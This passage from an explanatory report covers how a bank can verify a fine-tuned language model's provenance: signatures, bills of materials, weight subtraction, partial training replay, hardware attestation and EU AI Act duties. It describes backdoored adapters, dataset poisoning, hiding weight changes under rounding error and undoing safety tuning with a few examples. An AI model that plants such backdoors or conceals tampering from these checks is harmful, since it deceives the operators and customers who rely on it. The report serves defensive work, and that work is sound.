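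SLSA's build levels differ in how hard the provenance record is to forge. At level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps its signing key away from the code it runs, so a contractor's training script can't write its own provenance. According to Sigstore, a separate project aims to generate SLSA provenance for models trained on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud.

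OMS signatures don't yet include this information. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a GitHub proposal by ralphbean, suggests storing each further statement as its own signed record, tied to one digest for the whole model. A tuner or auditor could then add a statement without invalidating the publisher's signature. The signature would also stay valid if someone deleted a statement, so the bank would need a rule to reject any model that lacks the expected provenance.

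An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets, software and licences, usually in a standard format, CycloneDX or SPDX. It may not record how those components were combined.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) tested how much of this information public models provide. The study used an open-source tool to generate bills of materials from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which is generous because a fifth of the points come from required fields, such as the format's version number, that every bill contained. Only 39% of the bills named a dataset, 25% listed any hyperparameters, and 211 had a meaningful description.

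A bill of materials that names a dataset doesn't show which version the tuner used, or whether the tuner used it at all. Publishers may have better records that they don't share.

A bill of materials is more useful when software enforces it. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a cluster that checks a model's bill before letting the model run. The cluster refused a correctly signed model because of its licence. The bank could similarly refuse an adapter if the digest of the base model on the server doesn't match the one in the adapter's record. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a file for this purpose that would fix the exact versions of all the parts that have to work together.

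### Subtracting the base from the tuned model

If the bank receives the adapter separately, it can verify the base against the publisher's signature and remove the contractor's change by not loading the adapter. It can also run a suspicious request with and without the adapter. If the problem appears only with the adapter, the adapter is probably the cause, though a base model built to misbehave after tuning would give the same result.

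With a merged model, the bank can recover the change by subtracting the public base weights. Here is a matrix of four weights, tuned with LoRA at rank 1:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=W'-W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second row of $D$ is twice the first, so $D$ has rank 1, as the contractor promised. If the contractor had also secretly added 0.3 to the bottom-right weight, the last entry of $D$ would be −1.7, the second row would no longer be a multiple of the first, and the rank would be 2.

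Real merged weights need a test that allows for rounding, because software rounds them when it saves the file. The tester splits $D$ into independent directions, each with a strength, and counts those too strong to come from rounding. In the honest example the two strengths are 2.5 and 0, and in the tampered one they are about 2.27 and 0.066. If the software had rounded each weight to the nearest 0.01, rounding could account for a second strength of at most 0.01, so 0.066 would reveal the extra change.

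Rounding can hide a larger change in a full-sized matrix. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, possible values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights near 0.02, rounding errors that behaved like random noise would have a strength of about 0.0045 in their strongest direction, and the test could miss any extra change weaker than that. The contractor could instead merge and deliver the model at 32 bits, which would make the rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller but increase the file size from 16 to 32 gigabytes.

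The adapter's settings also specify which matrices LoRA changes. All the others should match the base, and the match should be exact if the file uses the same number format. A difference in every matrix might have an innocent cause, such as the contractor starting from another release of the base. An unexpectedly high rank can too, since merging two rank-16 adapters can produce a change of rank 32. In either case, the contractor's record is wrong or incomplete, and the bank should ask for an explanation before using the model.

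A harmful change can still pass the test. Lelle's backdoored rank-16 adapters would all pass a test for rank 16 after an ordinary merge. But the bank can approximate the adapter by keeping the 16 strongest directions in each matrix, then run a backdoor detector on that copy.

Quantization to 4 bits causes much larger rounding errors, so the bank should ask for the uncompressed merged model, run the test on it and then do the compression itself.

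None of this works for a hosted model. The provider could sign a statement about the weights it serves, but the bank would have no weights to hash or subtract. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest contracts in which the provider commits cryptographically to a snapshot of the model it serves. An auditor with access to the servers could then check whether the provider was serving that snapshot.

### Repeating the training

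To test the contractor's account of the training, the bank could train the adapter again from the same inputs. The result usually differs slightly, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

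Cesarano and Monperrus describe such differences as inherent to training. For a small job, PyTorch settings that fix the order of operations can often prevent them, though they usually slow training. The same run on the same kind of GPU with the same software can then give identical weights. Otherwise, the bank could repeat the run several times and check whether the contractor's adapter falls within the normal range. It should use the recorded seed, since Lelle's 7B adapters differed more between seeds than between clean and poisoned data.

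Repeating the training in full takes as much compute as the original run and gives the bank its own adapter, which it could use instead of the contractor's. Full repeats therefore make more sense for an auditor who has to judge someone else's model.

A proof-of-training-data protocol requires repeating only part of the training. Suppose the bank's 20,000 examples make 1,250 training steps of 16 examples each. Before training, the contractor records the digests of the dataset, the seed and the starting weights. During training, it saves the training state every 25 steps and records its digest. Afterwards, the bank picks 5 of the 50 25-step segments at random, reruns each from its saved starting state and checks that the result matches the next saved state, apart from rounding.

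This takes a tenth of the compute used for the original run. At rank 16, each checkpoint takes about half a gigabyte, including the optimizer state, so 50 checkpoints need about 25 gigabytes. Full fine-tuning of the same base model would need about 80 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 4 terabytes in all.

The chance of catching a dishonest contractor depends on how he spreads the poisoned examples. If he replaced 20 examples at random, they would fall in about 17 of the 50 stretches, and the bank would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of those. If he put all 20 in one stretch, the chance would be 10%. These figures assume that the bank can distinguish the effect of one changed example in a batch of 16 from rounding error. The method also does not detect poison in the dataset that the bank approved.

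### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the program also hashes its dataset and its finished adapter, the chip can sign a statement that links all three. The bank then doesn't have to take the contractor's word for which code ran on which data. But it does have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it needs to read the training program, because the chip would sign the same kind of statement for a malicious program.

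According to Erfan and colleagues, Atlas records a model's history using protected hardware and public logs, while AICert links the training settings and the dataset's digest to the resulting model in a single hardware-backed proof. Laminator produces hardware-attested statements about a model's properties. AIBoMGen generates a signed bill of materials during training, with digests of the data and details of the software environment.

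Cesarano and Monperrus write that the technique doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. This matters more for the base model than for the bank's adapter, which needs only a small training job. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) sets out which claims about training and release a system should enforce and how to evaluate it, but leaves the full experiments for later.

Commercial products are also at an early stage. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE introduced the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that allows a model's weights to run only on approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. The demonstration therefore shows how the checks would work, but provides little evidence about their security or cost on real machines.

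### Valid signatures on harmful models

An attacker who controls the system that builds and signs files can get a valid signature on a malicious file. Cesarano and Monperrus say this happened in early 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used library for calling language models. Attackers compromised a component in its automated build process and published a release that stole cloud credentials. The release carried valid signatures because the legitimate build system had produced it. An attacker who took over a training cluster could obtain valid provenance for a poisoned model in the same way.

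The signer can also lie. CoSAI's format allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a safety test, but the signature proves only who made the claim. CoSAI says users should trust a signer less after a false claim, which helps with the signer's next model but not with the one already in use. An honest signer can also be wrong, as when a contractor signs an adapter without noticing that the dataset used to train it was poisoned.

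Signatures make it harder to deny or hide what happened. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* points out that the public log exposes a rogue insider who signs a model under the company's identity, if somebody is watching the log. If the bank learned in October that one labeller had poisoned the dataset with digest `8c02...`, it could search its records and, the same day, withdraw every adapter and merged model trained on that file.

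## How EU law divides responsibility between the base provider and the tuner

Companies have to sign a model or hand over training records only if a contract or a law requires it. In the European Union, the main law is the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It sets duties for the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Companies that build AI systems on such a model, as the bank does, have different duties.

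### What a base provider must disclose

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a language model as general-purpose, with rare exceptions, if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act. For most large language models, a company can estimate the number of operations as

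$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process and four more to work out the adjustments. A base model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so it is well inside the definition.

The provider of such a model must document it for the companies that build on it and keep the documentation up to date. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its architecture, how to integrate it, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The list doesn't include digests or signatures, and a description of how the provider curated trillions of words wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned documents.

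The bank may not be entitled to even this much, because the Act exempts many open-source models. A model qualifies only if its publisher lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without payment, and makes its weights and basic information about it public. It doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission.

| Duty of the base provider | Ordinary general-purpose model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
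|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity protection for the model | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training the bank's base model took about a fourteenth of that. These rules therefore don't require its publisher to protect the weights from tampering, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk anyway.

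The Commission also treats anything a provider later does to its own model, including further training, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A 4-bit copy published by the provider is therefore probably still the same model in law, although the compression attacks described earlier show that a compressed copy can behave very differently from the original.

Some publishers exclude the EU in their licence terms. If the bank obtained such a model outside the EU and built it into a service for EU customers, the Commission would consider the bank the provider of the whole model, even if the bank hadn't changed any weights. The bank should check the licence for an EU exclusion before it downloads a model.

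### Dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). These are the dates that matter most to the bank:

| Rules | Date they apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
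| High-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

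A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the provider breaks these rules. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a separate channel for complaints from these companies about problems such as missing documentation or poor cybersecurity. The bank could use it against the provider of a closed model, but would have few grounds for complaint if its base were an exempt open model.

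### When a tuner becomes a provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when. In the Commission's guidelines, the tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only after a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses a threshold of one third of the original training compute:

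$$C_{\text{tuning}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{base}}$$

If the bank's 20,000 conversations average 500 tokens, they contain 10 million tokens. One pass over them takes about $6 \times 8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{7} = 4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and about a third less with LoRA, which doesn't calculate adjustments to the frozen weights. The ratio to the original training is

$$\frac{4.8 \times 10^{17}}{7.2 \times 10^{23}} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

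or about one part in 1.5 million. The number of weights is the same above and below the line, so only the amount of training data matters. The bank would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which means going through its file 500,000 times, before it reached the threshold.

If a tuner can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ if the original has systemic risk. For an 8-billion-weight model, the lower threshold corresponds to training on about 700 billion tokens. This is about a seventh of the threshold based on the model's actual compute, but the bank would still be far below it.

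A tuner that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes, including the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the tuner would also take on the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission and assessing the risks.

It isn't always obvious who the tuner is. When a contractor tunes a model on the bank's behalf, the bank is probably the modifier, since the guidelines treat a company as the provider if it has a model developed for it and puts that model on the market. When the bank tunes a hosted model through a provider's interface, the answer depends on the case. One important factor may be who controls the weights, which would point to the host.

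The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives dates in April and July 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models. The European Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, though, and the contents Mayer Brown describes match that text. The one-third threshold appears unchanged.

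### Arguments over the compute threshold

The Commission chose compute partly because a company can estimate it easily from the model's size and the amount of data. It also expects a modification on this scale to change a model noticeably and to use a lot of new data, which makes new documentation worthwhile. The threshold is relative because the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so tuners of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. Few tuners reached the relative threshold in 2025, but the Commission expects more to do so as they use more compute. In the meantime, a high threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork.

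Compute measures how much training a tuner did, not what the model learned. Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer most of the harmful requests they tested by fine-tuning it on only ten conversations, and some of the backdoors described earlier took fewer than 100 poisoned examples. A person who adds a malicious chat template does no training at all, so a test based on compute would never cover them.

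The Commission's two texts also differ on how firm the threshold is. The guidelines describe it as indicative and call for each case to be assessed. In the FAQ, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third threshold. Suppose a company uses 500 examples to remove refusals from a model with systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the Commission could argue that this significantly changed the risk, while the company could cite the FAQ and argue that it was a million times below the threshold.

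The guidelines also do not explain how to count compute when several companies tune a model in turn. If four companies each added 30% of the original compute, together they would have used more than the publisher did, but none would have exceeded a third on its own.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that tuning can give a model different biases and risks, but that below the threshold neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must update the model's documentation. The law firm thinks they imply that the original provider must, even though it didn't make the change. That would be hard to put into practice, because the publisher of an open model usually doesn't know who has tuned it.

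In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that tuners can undo a base model's safety features and so make rules for its original developer ineffective. One remedy they consider is to place duties directly on tuners.

Lowering the threshold far enough to include the bank would do little for integrity by itself, since an accurate record can still describe a poisoned dataset. A narrower rule might help more if it required anyone who distributes a tuned model to publish the digests of its exact base and its dataset, which voluntary bills of materials often leave out. Publishing them would take a few minutes, and a company that received the model could then check at least the base.

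### High-risk systems

A company far below the compute threshold can still have extensive duties because of how it uses the model. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. Answering questions about cards and fees isn't on the list, so the bank's assistant mainly has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

The bank could bring the assistant into the high-risk category by describing it too broadly. Mayer Brown explains that, under draft guidance from May 2026, a system its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses. The bank should therefore state in its instructions that the assistant doesn't assess creditworthiness, and make sure nobody uses it for that purpose.

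If the bank later tunes the same base to assess loan applications and puts the system into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little compute the tuning took. Article 15 of the Act, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, requires such a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the bank must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data and on "pre-trained components used in training", a phrase that covers a tampered base model.

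A stranger who poisons a scraped forum is clearly an unauthorised third party, but a publisher who plants a behaviour in its own model may not be one, because it has the right to change those weights. The bank would be unwise to rely on this distinction, since the requirement about pre-trained components doesn't depend on who tampered with them.

Article 15 also covers faults that no attacker caused, because it requires robustness against errors as well as cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that both require resilience against disruptions to performance. A server fault like Anthropic's could therefore be a compliance problem for a bank that used a hosted model to assess loans.

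How much protection is enough remains unclear. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could require pinned versions, a record of the dataset and tests on the final files, all of which an inspector could check. They can't sensibly require proof that the base model has no backdoor, because no scan can rule one out. Under certain conditions, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

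The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The bank could use its agreements to obtain the contractor's training records and the labelling company's account of who edited which conversations.

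Open-source suppliers are exempt from the written agreement unless they publish a general-purpose model. The publisher of an open model may therefore owe the bank no documents for a support assistant but need a written agreement with the bank for a loan system. It is unclear how the bank would get that agreement from a publisher that offers only a download page and a licence.

If the bank instead buys a finished chatbot and turns it into a loan assessor, the bank becomes the provider. The seller must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many sellers will probably rule them out, because they can do so with one sentence in their terms.

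The high-risk rules do not apply to a system already in use before 2 December 2027 until its design changes significantly. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital specifies whether a new adapter counts as such a change. Enforcement may also be uneven, because national authorities are largely responsible for it. Yicai reports that only eight member states had told the Commission about their central contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

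### Official guidance that doesn't bind

While the standards are missing, official advice on data security offers more practical detail than Article 15. In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking it with digests, and signing each trusted revision. It also covers poisoned data and data drift, a gradual change in the data a system receives after deployment. The advice applies to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones, so it fits the bank's support assistant better than Article 15 does. But nobody can fine the bank for ignoring it, and it gives the bank no right to a contractor's records. The bank can make up for this by writing the same checks into its contracts, including a requirement that the contractor deliver each batch of conversations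 with a signed digest.
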